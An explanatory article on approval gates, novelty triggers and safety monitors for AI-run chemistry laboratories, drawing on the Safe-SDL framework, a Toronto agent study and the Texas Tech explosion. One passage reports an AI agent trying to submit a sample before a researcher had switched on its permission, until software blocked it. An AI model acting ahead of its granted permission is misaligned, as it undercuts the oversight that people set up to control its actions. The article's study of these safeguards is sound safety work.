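# Human approval gates for experiments outside validated conditions in self-driving chemistry laboratories

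## What an approval gate is and where the practice comes from

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results inform the next choice. Chemists use these laboratories to look for better reaction conditions, new molecules and new materials. The optimizer is the algorithm or AI agent that proposes the next experiment. A campaign is a series of experiments with one stated objective and one set of limits. An approval gate is a point at which the laboratory must wait for an authorized person, usually a chemist, to approve a proposed experiment before running it.

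Most proposals do not need to stop at the gate. A laboratory assesses certain reagents, quantities and conditions in advance and accepts them for use without further review. These make up its validated envelope. A rule or score, called the trigger, sends a proposal to the gate when it falls outside the envelope, for instance because it calls for a higher temperature than anyone has assessed or a reagent that is new to the platform. The proposal then stays on hold until the reviewer decides. An experiment outside the envelope has not been assessed yet, but it is not necessarily dangerous.

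### One experiment from proposal to result

*A field guide to flow chemistry for synthetic organic chemists* describes a typical closed-loop optimization by Klavs Jensen's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The chemists wanted good conditions for making sonidegib, a cancer drug, on a robotic platform that pumps solutions through small reactors. Planning software suggested a route, and the chemists judged whether it was feasible. They then gave the optimizer five variables: a reagent and a reactor volume, each chosen from a list, and numerical values for a time, a ratio of starting materials and a temperature. The optimizer searched for settings that gave both high yield and high productivity, and found them in 15 experiments over 13 hours.

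In each turn of the loop, the optimizer fits a surrogate model, a statistical approximation of how the outcome depends on the settings, to the results so far. A sampling method then uses the model to pick the next settings. Control software turns these into instructions for pumps and heaters, the mixture reacts, and an instrument analyses what comes out. The software converts the measurement into a score, which the optimizer uses to update the model. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes an experiment as "self-driving" when it combines such a model and sampling method with automated equipment.

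The gate comes after the optimizer has picked the settings and before the control software sends instructions to the equipment. The proposal is still a row of numbers and reagent names, so stopping it only delays the work. Once the pumps have started, somebody has to choose between finishing the reaction and shutting it down halfway, which can create its own hazards.

An approval gate might have been of little use in the sonidegib campaign. The optimizer could only pick reagents from its list, so if the chemists had assessed every available combination of settings, every proposal was within the validated conditions. A gate is useful when the optimizer is allowed to go beyond such a list, or when the chemists have set ranges wider than the conditions they assessed.

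*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval gate that stopped an AI agent at the University of Toronto. The agent chose which samples from a 28-well plate to send to an analytical instrument. A researcher had to approve the limits of the campaign and, separately, switch on the agent's permission to act. When the agent tried to submit a sample before the researcher had done so, the software blocked the submission, and the agent posted its request in a shared project room for the researcher to review. With permission on, the agent worked within the limits without asking about each sample, and it once ran for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher.

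During that campaign, the software refused or deferred 12 requests among 465 tool calls, mostly for routine reasons such as a full queue or a sample that was already queued. None of the checks assessed whether the chemistry was hazardous, and people had prepared the reactions themselves. Liu and colleagues say they have not tested a campaign in which a predefined condition pauses the run, calls for human review, and lets the run resume or end on the person's decision. Their experiment therefore shows that software can reliably withhold an instrument from an agent, but it does not test a chemist's review of a risky proposal.

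### The envelope and the other safeguards around it

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework from a group of Chinese institutes, puts the idea of an envelope into mathematics. Let x stand for the state of the laboratory: temperatures, pressures, the positions of robots, the stock of materials. The permitted operating domain is then

C = {x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, for i = 1, …, m}

where each function cᵢ encodes one requirement. If a reactor must stay below 80 °C, the function is the temperature minus 80, and a reactor at 75 °C passes with a value of −5. *Safe-SDL* adds a stricter region, which it calls the safety envelope: the states from which the system can be sure of staying within its limits later on. The reactor at 75 °C may fail that stricter test. If the reaction is releasing heat faster than the cooling can remove it, the temperature is acceptable now and will not be in a few minutes.

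A laboratory's validated envelope is usually simpler than this, a record of what somebody has assessed and accepted. The record is necessary because a trigger needs a documented limit to compare a proposal with. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* holds that unattended operation requires formal safety cases and documented limits. If nobody has considered a reagent, there may be no function cᵢ to evaluate for it.

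Laboratories have other safeguards that are easy to confuse with an approval gate. One is the interlock, a device or control that blocks a dangerous action regardless of what the software commands or the reviewer approves. Approval at a gate should therefore never disable an interlock. Caltech's *Guidance for Unattended Experiments* lists some fail-safe controls that can serve as interlocks, including protection against temperature overshoot and automatic flow shut-offs. These respond to a physical quantity, so they work at any hour without human judgement. However, they cannot detect that a proposed mixture is new, and they act only after something has begun to go wrong.

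In live monitoring, people or sensors watch the experiment as it runs. *Safe-SDL* proposes an automated form in which a controller checks each command from the AI against the safe region and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest safe command. But monitoring can only use what the sensors detect. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile laboratory robots, notes that their usual navigation sensors miss vials, contaminated gloves and spills on the floor, and that a robot may drop a vial without detecting it.

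Review after a run can catch wrong conclusions, but it cannot prevent anything that happened during the run. In Toronto, three organic chemists independently checked the agent's identification of the reaction product, long after the product had been made.

An approval gate is most similar to an automatic check before execution. In *Safe-SDL*, the platform simulates each operation, tests it against the constraints, and aborts it if it fails. A human gate adds a hold, during which a person can approve an operation that the rule alone would have rejected. This is valuable in research because the interesting experiment is often just beyond what the laboratory has done before.

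### Who decides what is anomalous

Writers on self-driving laboratories often rank them by autonomy, using scales borrowed from self-driving cars. Tobias and Wahab (2025) describe a five-level scale in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*. At level 1, machines help with single tasks such as dispensing liquids. At level 2, software takes over some intellectual work, such as drafting a protocol. A level 3 system runs whole cycles of experiment and analysis by itself and needs "human intervention only for anomalies". A level 4 system also revises hypotheses. Level 5 is a complete artificial researcher, which nobody had built when they wrote. They place most current self-driving laboratories at level 3.

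Before a person can intervene in an anomalous case, someone has to recognise that it is anomalous. If nobody is watching, the software has to do this, using either a definition that people wrote beforehand or its own confidence estimate. *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* notes that machine-learning models often perform well within the range of their training and poorly in unexplored chemistry, while an autonomous agent must itself judge when its predictions are good enough to act on. Its judgement is therefore likely to be worst where a second opinion matters most. A predefined list of assessed reagents does not have this problem, though it may have others.

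Tobias and Wahab also present a scale with one axis for hardware and one for software. The software axis, which is more useful for thinking about gates, depends on who sets the search space (the allowed variables and values) and who picks the individual experiments. In most closed loops, people set the space and the computer picks the experiments, so chemists can compare the whole space with the validated envelope once, before the campaign begins. At the highest software level, the computer also sets the space, so a check made on the first day is weak evidence of what the optimizer will propose on the tenth.

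### Approval rules older than AI

Laboratories had approval rules long before they had optimizers. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created its laboratory standard, 29 CFR 1910.1450, in 1990. The standard requires employers to write a chemical hygiene plan, which sets out procedures and protective measures for work with hazardous chemicals. Under paragraph (e)(3)(v), as reproduced by FindLaw, the plan must state the circumstances in which an operation "shall require prior approval from the employer or the employer's designee before implementation", but the employer chooses those circumstances.

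A laboratory could comply fully with the approval clause and still have no approval rule for explosives. OSHA's *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* defines a hazardous chemical as one that poses a health hazard or is a simple asphyxiant. It classes explosive, flammable and self-igniting substances separately as physical hazards, which it addresses mainly through training.

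Industrial plants work under a stricter rule, OSHA's process safety standard (29 CFR 1910.119), which applies to processes that hold large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Paragraph (l) requires written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures, except for like-for-like replacements. Engineers call this management of change. *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study by the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, illustrates the principle with a Department of Energy manual on explosives. Under the manual, a contractor who wants to depart from a mandatory safety requirement submits a written request, an experienced engineer reviews it, and an approved request must include a plan for the risks of the change.

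That practice is harder to apply in a research laboratory than in a plant, where the normal process is known and a change stands out. Laboratory work changes constantly, and the Board found no guidelines on how laboratories should manage those changes. A validated envelope is one way to address this, since it gives the laboratory a fixed baseline and lets experiments inside it run without approval.

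Some universities do specify which work needs approval. Kent State University requires the principal investigator, the professor in charge of the research, to approve unattended operations, new operations with reactions that are pressurized or release a lot of heat, work outside normal office hours, and any "significant deviation" from an approved protocol. Work already under way also needs approval to continue if equipment fails or the procedure gives unexpected and potentially hazardous results.

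A self-driving laboratory that runs through the night works unattended and outside office hours, so the list's triggers for those conditions would flag every proposal and not help the reviewer distinguish between them. The triggers for new exothermic work and for significant deviation can distinguish between proposals. But Kent State leaves it to the investigator to define a significant deviation, and software would need that definition as a number or a list. Caltech forbids researchers to leave a first-time scale-up unattended, even with signed approval.

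### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an energetic compound, one that can release a great deal of heat or explode, when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the two professors in charge of his laboratory, which worked on ways of detecting explosives, had set a limit of 100 milligrams on the amount anyone could make, but they had told only some of the students, and only by word of mouth. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100-milligram limit, and they thought 200 to 300 milligrams was about right.

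The student and a junior colleague wanted one batch large enough for all their tests, so they decided to make about 10 grams, a hundred times the limit. They had noticed that small amounts did not ignite or explode on impact when wet, and assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way. They did not ask the professors, and no written laboratory, department or university policy required them to.

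The research contract required advance approval for work with human subjects, laboratory animals and recombinant DNA. The university's chemical hygiene plan, modelled on the OSHA standard, also had a pre-approval rule, but it covered health hazards and not explosions. For everything else, the laboratory relied on students to judge when to consult someone more experienced. Requiring approval "only for anomalies" has the same weakness, because it relies on the software to detect when approval is needed.

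An earlier near-miss in the same research groups shows that a review after the run can do little. A student mixed up units and made 30 grams of a known energetic material. The professor found out by asking at a group meeting how much there was, and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student who was later injured was working in the laboratory at the time and saw this happen.

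After the explosion, a safety board for the wider research programme recommended a 500-milligram limit. The Texas Tech professors chose 50 milligrams, and a university committee documented the decision. The funding agency began requiring written protocols and had outside experts review them. In June 2015 the Chemical Safety Board (2015) closed its recommendation to the university as acceptably met, based on a revised chemical hygiene plan and a training programme.

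The case involved no automation, and the Board also blames poor training, weak oversight and other failures, so it is unclear whether an approval gate alone would have saved the student's hand. A self-driving platform would hold its quantity limit in software instead of relying on senior students to pass it on. But a software limit can still be changed without approval. About 20 minutes after approving the Toronto campaign, the researcher raised its limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval step. This was harmless for injections into an analytical instrument, but it would be dangerous if the limit were on grams of an explosive.

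### What goes missing when nobody stands at the bench

*Safe-SDL* argues that traditional laboratory safety assumes that a person is present, uses judgement and can step in. A trained chemist recognises and responds to the early signs of a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction and the faster reaction makes more heat. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, and designers must now build it into the system explicitly. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective by Shi Xuan Leong and colleagues that later appeared in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, compares self-driving laboratories with other autonomous technologies such as cars. It calls for safeguards against everything from near-misses to catastrophic failures as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry.

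Chemists at the bench are fallible, and two of them made the decision at Texas Tech. Tobias and Wahab think self-driving laboratories could make research safer overall because people get tired and inattentive, and they add that the small quantities in use limit the scale of most accidents. They worry about supervision when machines may control the experiments for weeks at a time.

An approval gate restores the chemist's judgement before a run, but relies on sensors and interlocks to detect problems during it, such as an overheating vessel. Tobias and Wahab want responsible people to review and approve all experimental plans and executable code, whereas the Toronto group had a researcher approve a campaign once. They also ask for plans and code to be locked after approval, so that the experiment that runs is the one the reviewer saw.

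## Detecting that proposed conditions lie outside the validated envelope

The chemist at an approval gate reviews only the proposals that the trigger sends, so if the trigger misses a dangerous one, the platform runs it without review. Most triggers compare the proposed settings with those the laboratory has already used, by methods that range from simple limits on each variable to statistical models that estimate their own error. A trigger can also estimate how much harm the reaction could do, which is a separate question from whether the settings are unfamiliar.

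An invented example makes the triggers easier to compare. A laboratory runs a heat-releasing reaction in a flow reactor and varies the temperature, the concentration of the starting material and the residence time, which is how long the mixture stays in the reactor. The chemists have run 12 experiments without trouble and accepted those conditions. They used four pairings of temperature and concentration, each at residence times of 2, 6 and 10 minutes:

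- 40 °C and 0.5 M (moles per litre)
- 100 °C and 0.5 M
- 70 °C and 1.25 M
- 40 °C and 2 M

In other words, they kept hot mixtures dilute and concentrated mixtures cool. The optimizer now proposes 100 °C, 2 M and 6 minutes.

### Limits on single parameters

The simplest trigger checks separately that each setting lies between a minimum and a maximum. A proposal to run a reaction at 100 °C and 2 M for 6 minutes can pass if the laboratory has used each of those settings before, even if it has never used 100 °C and 2 M together.

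Limits like these are easy to apply, and anyone can read them. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample description of a heater that accepts target temperatures from 4 to 150 °C. A range like this describes what the heater can do regardless of what is in the reactor, so it cannot replace limits on the chemistry.

Drug manufacturers have long known that combining separately acceptable ranges does not guarantee acceptable product quality. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration defines the "design space" as the combinations of settings that a manufacturer has shown to give acceptable quality. A manufacturer can find an acceptable range for one setting by varying it while holding the others constant, but the guidance states that a combination of such ranges is not a design space. In its example, two settings affect how fast a tablet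 dissolves. The second may go up to 1.5 when the first is 46, but a manufacturer who wants fixed limits for each setting has to accept a smaller region, with the first between 44 and 53 and the second no higher than 1.1.

The same remedy works in the flow reactor. If the laboratory lowers its limits to 70 °C and 1.25 M, every combination within those limits lies between conditions it has tested, but the laboratory also gives up half of the region that its experiments surround.

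### The convex hull of tested points

The convex hull is the smallest region without dents that contains all the tested points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. A proposal x lies inside if it is a weighted average of the tested points xᵢ:

x = Σ λᵢxᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

In the example, all 12 experiments satisfy

(T − 40)/60 + (C − 0.5)/1.5 ≤ 1

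where T is the temperature in °C and C the concentration in M. Any weighted average of them must satisfy it too. The proposal gives 1 + 1 = 2, so it lies outside the hull and the trigger holds it.

Conditions inside the hull can still be dangerous. Methane burns in air at roughly 5 to 15 per cent by volume. If a laboratory had safely tested 2 per cent and 25 per cent, 10 per cent would fall inside its hull. A geometric check would not detect the danger, because both tested mixtures are safe.

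Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) note in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* that a convex hull becomes harder to calculate as the number of variables grows, and that it can contain large empty regions.

### Distance to the nearest tested point

A distance trigger can find those empty regions. It measures how far the proposal lies from the closest experiment,

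d(x) = minᵢ ‖x − xᵢ‖

and holds the proposal if the distance exceeds a cut-off. A common variant averages the distances to several neighbours, so that one isolated experiment does not make its whole surroundings look familiar.

The result depends heavily on units. With raw numbers, the proposal is only 1.5 away from the experiment at 100 °C, 0.5 M and 6 minutes, because only the concentration differs. Each experiment at 70 or 100 °C is 4 away from its nearest neighbour, because their residence times differ by 4 minutes. The proposal is therefore closer to its nearest experiment than half of the laboratory's own experiments are to theirs, even though it lies in an untested corner.

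Rescaling each variable to run from 0 to 1 over its tested range fixes this. The nearest experiment is then the one at 70 °C and 1.25 M, at a distance of 0.71, while neighbouring experiments are 0.5 apart. But the rescaling assumes that going from 40 to 100 °C matters as much as going from 0.5 to 2 M, which is a chemical judgement. If ten degrees near the top of the range matter more than thirty near the bottom, a plain distance will not reflect that.

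Software can estimate how densely past data fill the region around the proposed conditions, instead of measuring the distance to one neighbour. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on each data point and adds the bumps together. On materials data, the resulting measure gave high dissimilarity scores to chemical groups that chemists consider unrelated.

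### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression, where it measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, allowing for correlations between variables. Let X be a table with one row for each experiment and one column for each term in the regression, including a constant. The leverage of a proposal x is

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The average leverage of the experiments is p/n, where p is the number of model terms, including the constant, and n is the number of experiments. The usual warning value is three times that average, h* = 3p/n. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS* leaves the constant out of p, so it writes the same value as 3(p + 1)/n. The factor of three is a convention, and *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones*, a drug-design study, uses 2.5.

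A regression on the three settings plus a constant has four terms, so the warning value for the 12 experiments is 1.0. The untested corner has a leverage of 0.78, so it passes, and it would also pass with a factor of 2.5. It would still pass if all 12 experiments were repeated, because that would halve both the leverage and the warning value.

This happens because the regression assumes that temperature and concentration act separately. If their effects add up, experiments that were hot and dilute, or cool and concentrated, are good evidence about a mixture that is both hot and concentrated. Adding a term for the product of temperature and concentration removes that assumption and raises the corner's leverage to 6.3, against a new warning value of 1.25. A laboratory that uses leverage should therefore check which interactions its regression includes.

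### How the geometric triggers compare on real data

Sahigara and colleagues tested several of these methods on models that predict how strongly chemicals accumulate in living organisms. The models used five numerical descriptors of each molecule and were trained on 378 compounds. For each method, they counted the new compounds that fell outside the domain and compared the model's error on those compounds with its error on the rest. A useful trigger should flag the compounds the model predicts badly, so the error should be much larger outside the domain than inside it.

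| Method | Flagged, first test set (of 95) | Flagged, second test set (of 108) | Extra error of flagged compounds, first set | Extra error, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-parameter limits | 0 | 2 | none flagged | 1.80 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| Average distance to five nearest compounds | 8 | 13 | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre (equivalent to leverage) | 6 | 5 | −0.17 | 0.16 |
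| Density of nearby compounds | 29 | 46 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

The errors are in logarithmic units. The second test set came from another source and differed more from the training compounds.

The hull flagged almost a quarter of the first set, and the model predicted those compounds slightly better than the others. A gate with that trigger would have given the reviewer a lot of unnecessary work. The nearest-neighbour method looks best here, but its results were weaker with a second model for the same property. It flagged only one compound in the first set, which the second model predicted better than average, and its advantage on the second set shrank to 0.13.

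The comparison shows that two reasonable definitions of "outside" can classify a quarter of all cases differently, although it tested molecules rather than reaction conditions and measured prediction error rather than harm. A laboratory can run the same comparison on its own past experiments before choosing a definition.

### The standard deviation of a Gaussian process

Many optimizers already use a Gaussian process as their surrogate model. For each proposal, it gives a predicted outcome and a standard deviation, and a trigger can hold any proposal whose standard deviation exceeds a cut-off. The square of the standard deviation is

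σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + σₙ²I)⁻¹k(x)

The kernel k measures how closely the outcomes at two settings are related. The term k(x, x) is the uncertainty before any experiments. The vector k(x) relates the proposal to each past experiment, the matrix K relates those experiments to one another, σₙ² is the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the uncertainty the experiments have removed.

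A common kernel is k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two settings and s is the standard deviation before any experiments. The length scale ℓ controls how far an experiment's influence reaches, and it affects the trigger more than anything else does.

Suppose that s is 20 percentage points of yield and the measurements have no noise. On the scale from 0 to 1, a length scale of 0.5 gives the untested corner a standard deviation of 18 points, and a length scale of 2 gives it 3 points. A cut-off of 10 points would hold the proposal at the shorter length scale and release it at the longer one, although the 12 experiments are the same.

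Software usually fits the length scale to the data. After that, the uncertainty formula uses the settings of past experiments but not their results, so a surprising result can raise the uncertainty only by changing the fit. *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) notes that when the model does not suit the data, the usual fitting method can give intervals that are too narrow or too wide.

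Both errors occur in practice. *Diagnosing and fixing common problems in Bayesian optimization for molecule design* (2024) shows that a length scale that is too long makes a model overconfident where it has no data. *ALABI* (2026), a paper on statistical inference, shows that length scales that are far too short make the predictions oscillate and the uncertainty bands much wider. Overconfidence is more dangerous for a gate, but excessive uncertainty also does harm if it fills the reviewer's queue with ordinary proposals.

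Optimizers often choose experiments whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, because those results can improve the model most. An approval gate triggered by the standard deviation of the same predictions will tend to hold those experiments for review.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets aside some completed experiments, called the calibration set, and measures the model's error on each one instead of relying on the model's own estimate of its error. For intervals that should contain the true result 90 per cent of the time, the software sorts the n calibration errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 19 calibration experiments, that is the 18th. If that error is 6 percentage points of yield, every new prediction gets an interval of ±6 points.

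In this basic form, conformal prediction cannot flag new conditions, because the interval is ±6 points at the untested corner, the same as at 70 °C and 1.25 M. To get intervals that widen in unfamiliar regions, the software has to divide each calibration error by a local estimate of uncertainty, such as the standard deviation of a Gaussian process, but this brings back the length-scale problem.

*Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) states that the guarantee is marginal and holds under exchangeability. "Marginal" means that the 90 per cent is an average over all cases, so the intervals could be right for every ordinary proposal but wrong for every unusual one. Exchangeability means that the new experiment can be treated as if it came from the same pool as the calibration experiments. An optimizer breaks this condition whenever it uses earlier results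 to choose conditions in a new region, which is when the gate needs the guarantee.

A laboratory can use the same ranking more directly by applying it to distances instead of prediction errors. An ordinary proposal would lie farther from the tested points than all 19 calibration experiments do only about one time in 20. A trigger that flags proposals this far away therefore has a known rate of false alarms among ordinary proposals, but the laboratory can't infer from that rate how many dangerous proposals the trigger will catch.

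### How well uncertainty estimates hold up outside the training data

*Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, argues that models can give confident but wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs. It describes estimating uncertainty reliably across diverse chemical systems as an open research problem.

*Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for models that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms. It tested their uncertainty estimates on seven catalysis datasets outside their training data. For the vast majority of these datasets, higher estimated uncertainty still went with higher error. However, calibration was much worse than on familiar data, and the uncertainty intervals were wider, which suggests that the models were underconfident.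 The paper also found that conformal prediction needs a calibration set that matches the test data.

If this pattern carries over to reactions, the ranking of proposals by uncertainty is more trustworthy than the uncertainty values themselves. Reviewing the most uncertain few per cent would then be safer than relying on a fixed cut-off of, say, 10 percentage points of yield. The pattern may not carry over, because those models learn from large simulated datasets and a reaction campaign may have a dozen experiments. A laboratory also cannot assume that its own model will overestimate uncertainty rather than underestimate it.

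The evidence is thin partly because few people have studied the question. *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) reports that no earlier benchmark for materials models tested accuracy and uncertainty together on unfamiliar data, and introduces one with 1,375 tasks. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock, 2026) proposes a version of the Gaussian process that gave better calibrated predictions than the standard one when the model did not suit the data. Neither paper measures how often a trigger catches a hazardous reaction.

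### Heat release, and why novelty is not danger

A perfect estimate of uncertainty about yield would still not tell the chemist whether the reactor might burst. For that, the trigger needs a physical quantity. One of the simplest is the adiabatic temperature rise, the amount by which the mixture would heat up if the reaction ran to completion and no heat escaped:

ΔT = heat of reaction × concentration ÷ volumetric heat capacity

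Suppose that the reaction in the example releases 150 kJ per mole, and that warming a litre of the mixture by one kelvin takes 1.8 kJ. The temperature rise is then 150 × 0.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 42 K, at 0.5 M, and about 167 K at 2 M. The software can add this rise to the starting temperature to get a worst case, then compare it with a known danger point, such as the temperature at which the mixture begins to decompose, assumed here to be 180 °C.

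| Conditions | Already tested? | Adiabatic rise | Worst-case temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 °C, 0.5 M | Yes | 42 K | 82 °C |
| 100 °C, 0.5 M | Yes | 42 K | 142 °C |
| 70 °C, 1.25 M | Yes | 104 K | 174 °C |
| 40 °C, 2 M | Yes | 167 K | 207 °C |
| 100 °C, 2 M | No | 167 K | 267 °C |
| 40 °C, 0.05 M | No | 4 K | 44 °C |

The mixture at 40 °C and 2 M is dangerous, but the laboratory has already run it three times, so no trigger based on novelty will hold it for approval. Those runs went well because the reactor removed heat as fast as the reaction produced it. If the cooling fails, the mixture can pass its decomposition temperature, and the three successful runs provide very little evidence about that risk.

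The mixture at 40 °C and 0.05 M is ten times more dilute than anything the laboratory has tried, but it is not dangerous, at least as far as heat is concerned. Single-parameter limits and a convex-hull check would both hold it for review, and a chemist would quickly approve it.

Statistical novelty is defined relative to the laboratory's records, so it does not measure danger, which depends on the chemicals and equipment. The two often occur together because chemists have less reason to expect a harmless result under unfamiliar conditions. A gate that holds proposals flagged for either novelty or danger covers more cases but requires more reviews.

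The heat calculation requires the heat of reaction. If nobody has measured it, as may be the case for a new reaction, the software should hold the proposal rather than assume a value of zero. The calculation also gives the size of the temperature rise but not its speed, and it leaves out gas, pressure, toxicity and any further heat from decomposition.

A trigger based only on temperature, concentration and residence time gives the same result for a millilitre and for ten litres, although a large vessel loses heat much more slowly for its volume. It would have missed the change in scale at Texas Tech, where the student assumed that a batch a hundred times the limit would behave like the small samples. Quantity therefore needs its own limit. New reagents also need a separate check, because they can't be placed on a temperature or concentration axis.

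### Safe-SDL: from fixed limits to simulated experiments

The *Safe-SDL* framework combines several of these ideas. It uses constraints to define an operational design domain, the set of permitted states. A constraint can be a limit on one variable or an inequality that links several, so the boundary of the convex hull in the example could be written directly as constraints. Constraints can also cover chemical compatibility and the order of steps.

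For the stricter safety envelope, *Safe-SDL* uses functions hⱼ(x) that must all stay at or above zero. Their values show how much margin is left. During a run, the controller limits how fast that margin may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

If the limit is 80 °C, then h = 80 − T. With γ = 0.2 per minute, the temperature may rise by 4 K per minute at 60 °C but by only 1 K per minute at 75 °C. This works only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. When a reaction makes heat faster than the cooling can remove it, no command will satisfy the inequality, so it makes sense to check the proposal before the run.

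*Safe-SDL* simulates the whole course of an operation before it is run. In its main example, an AI planner proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the command, and the planner changes it to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. A trigger based only on the starting temperature and final concentrations could not distinguish these two plans. However, the simulation needs reaction rates and heat data, and *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that new reactions may require conservative assumptions until someone measures these values.

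At intermediate levels of autonomy, the system should refer an operation to a person for review when it approaches the boundary of the domain or meets a novel situation. The margin h could trigger referral near the boundary, but the framework specifies no score or cut-off for novelty.

The evidence is stronger for parts of the design than for the whole. *Safe-SDL* cites existing laboratory software that implements some of those parts, and benchmarks in which AI models failed to recognise laboratory hazards. The benchmarks show a need for safeguards but do not test the ones proposed. *Safe-SDL* calls the catalyst case a documented intervention but names no reaction or apparatus and gives no measurements. It defines a false-positive rate (the share of safe operations that the system wrongly flags) but does not report one, and it leaves empirical deployment results to future versions.

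### Low confidence and stale measurements as triggers

A proposal can also be unsafe to run because the software lacks current data on the state of the equipment. If the last temperature reading is ten minutes old, the reactor may already be outside the envelope when an ordinary proposal arrives. In Zhang and colleagues' design of October 2026, the AI model would report a confidence score for each action and a summary of the quality of the instrument data. If confidence falls below a preset threshold or the data are stale, the system would switch to read-only operation, ask a person for confirmation, or move to a safer reduced mode.

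The model's confidence is not trusted by default. Whoever trains such a model would have to calibrate its confidence score against failed actions, using cases kept out of training, and publish the calibration error and the threshold. The interlocks would apply regardless of the model's confidence.

A separate monitor, which they also name Safe-SDL, would watch the physical limits. It takes the smallest of three margins, each divided by a fixed scale s so that they are comparable:

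m = min{(T_crit − T)/s_T, (F_max − F)/s_F, (d − d_safe)/s_d}

Here T is the temperature, F the robot's contact force and d its distance from protected glassware. With margins of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.4, the result is the smallest, 0.4, and the system would block the action if the required minimum were 0.5. A large temperature margin therefore cannot compensate for a robot arm that is too close to a flask. Temperature is the only chemical condition in the formula, and Zhang and colleagues say that chemical and pressure hazards outside the specification need separate controls and human approval.

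So far, the group has implemented only the engine that controls devices, the software that connects to them, and a database that logs commands and events. It has not trained the AI model, so there is no confidence score to trigger a request. Hardware tests and safety statistics are also still to come.

The evaluation plan is still useful because it would measure how often the gate stops hazardous actions, how often it stops normal ones, and how long the system takes to reach a safe state after a fault. These measurements are missing from the rest of this literature. Researchers would deliberately introduce labelled faults, in simulation or under controlled conditions. A laboratory that has had no accidents may have a good trigger, or its optimizer may never have proposed anything dangerous.

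## Detecting that a proposal introduces a new reagent or combination

Suppose the optimizer for the flow reactor proposes 70 °C, 1.25 M and 6 minutes, but with a solvent the platform has never used. The laboratory has already run an experiment at those settings, so the distance to the nearest tested point is zero and the numerical triggers let the proposal through. But the 12 past experiments are poor evidence of what a mixture containing the new solvent will do.

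Software can represent the solvent as numbers too, commonly by giving each solvent its own column, with a 1 for the one in use and a 0 for the others. Any swap then changes two columns and moves the proposal a distance of √2, whether the new solvent is harmless or reacts violently with the starting material. Numerical descriptions of molecular structure would give different distances for different swaps, but those distances measure structural similarity, and similar molecules can differ greatly in hazard. A trigger for new reagents therefore has to check what the reagent is and which materials it will contact.

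### What is in the bottle

The platform first has to identify the material the proposal refers to. Chemists identify materials by registry number or by SMILES, a text code for molecular structure in which ethanol is CCO. OSU NLP Group's *Safety Check*, a tool that AI agents can call, accepts SMILES, a systematic name or a common name.

Identifiers such as SMILES codes specify a molecule but not its grade, concentration or physical form. Jessica Nichols and two colleagues at Dow give an example in *Lies of Omission in Safety Data Sheets* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2025). Suppliers typically sell 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine, a common analytical reagent, with at least 30 per cent water. In that form it counts as a desensitized explosive, and the risk of explosion rises if the water content falls. The wet and dry materials have the same SMILES code, so the platform's record must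 also include the water content.

### Approved lists and blocked lists

Next, the software checks the laboratory's list of approved reagents and holds the proposal if the material is not on it. Each entry should state the form, the highest concentration and the uses that the chemists considered. For example, approval to rinse a flask with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, at room temperature should not cover heating the solvent in a sealed reactor. Chemists have documented its potentially explosive decomposition, but safety data sheets usually leave this out, according to the AIChE article.

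The Toronto platform has an approved list of this kind for instrument methods, and its software refuses any method not on it. For the reagents, Liu and colleagues relied on experimental chemists, who reviewed the design after the agent proposed six oxidant systems from what the laboratory had available.

A blocklist is useful against misuse, but it cannot detect that a reagent is new to the laboratory, because it lets through any material not on it. *Safe-SDL* describes how ChemCrow, an AI agent that plans chemical syntheses, uses lists of weapons precursors and regulated substances to intercept requests for prohibited compounds. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents in chemistry, suggests combining controlled-chemical checks with protocol validation and human approval before high-risk actions.

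### Hazard classes and structural warning groups

If a reagent is not on the approved list, the software can collect its known hazards before a chemist reviews it. A good first source is the safety data sheet, which gives the reagent's hazard classes under the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), an international scheme for labelling chemicals.

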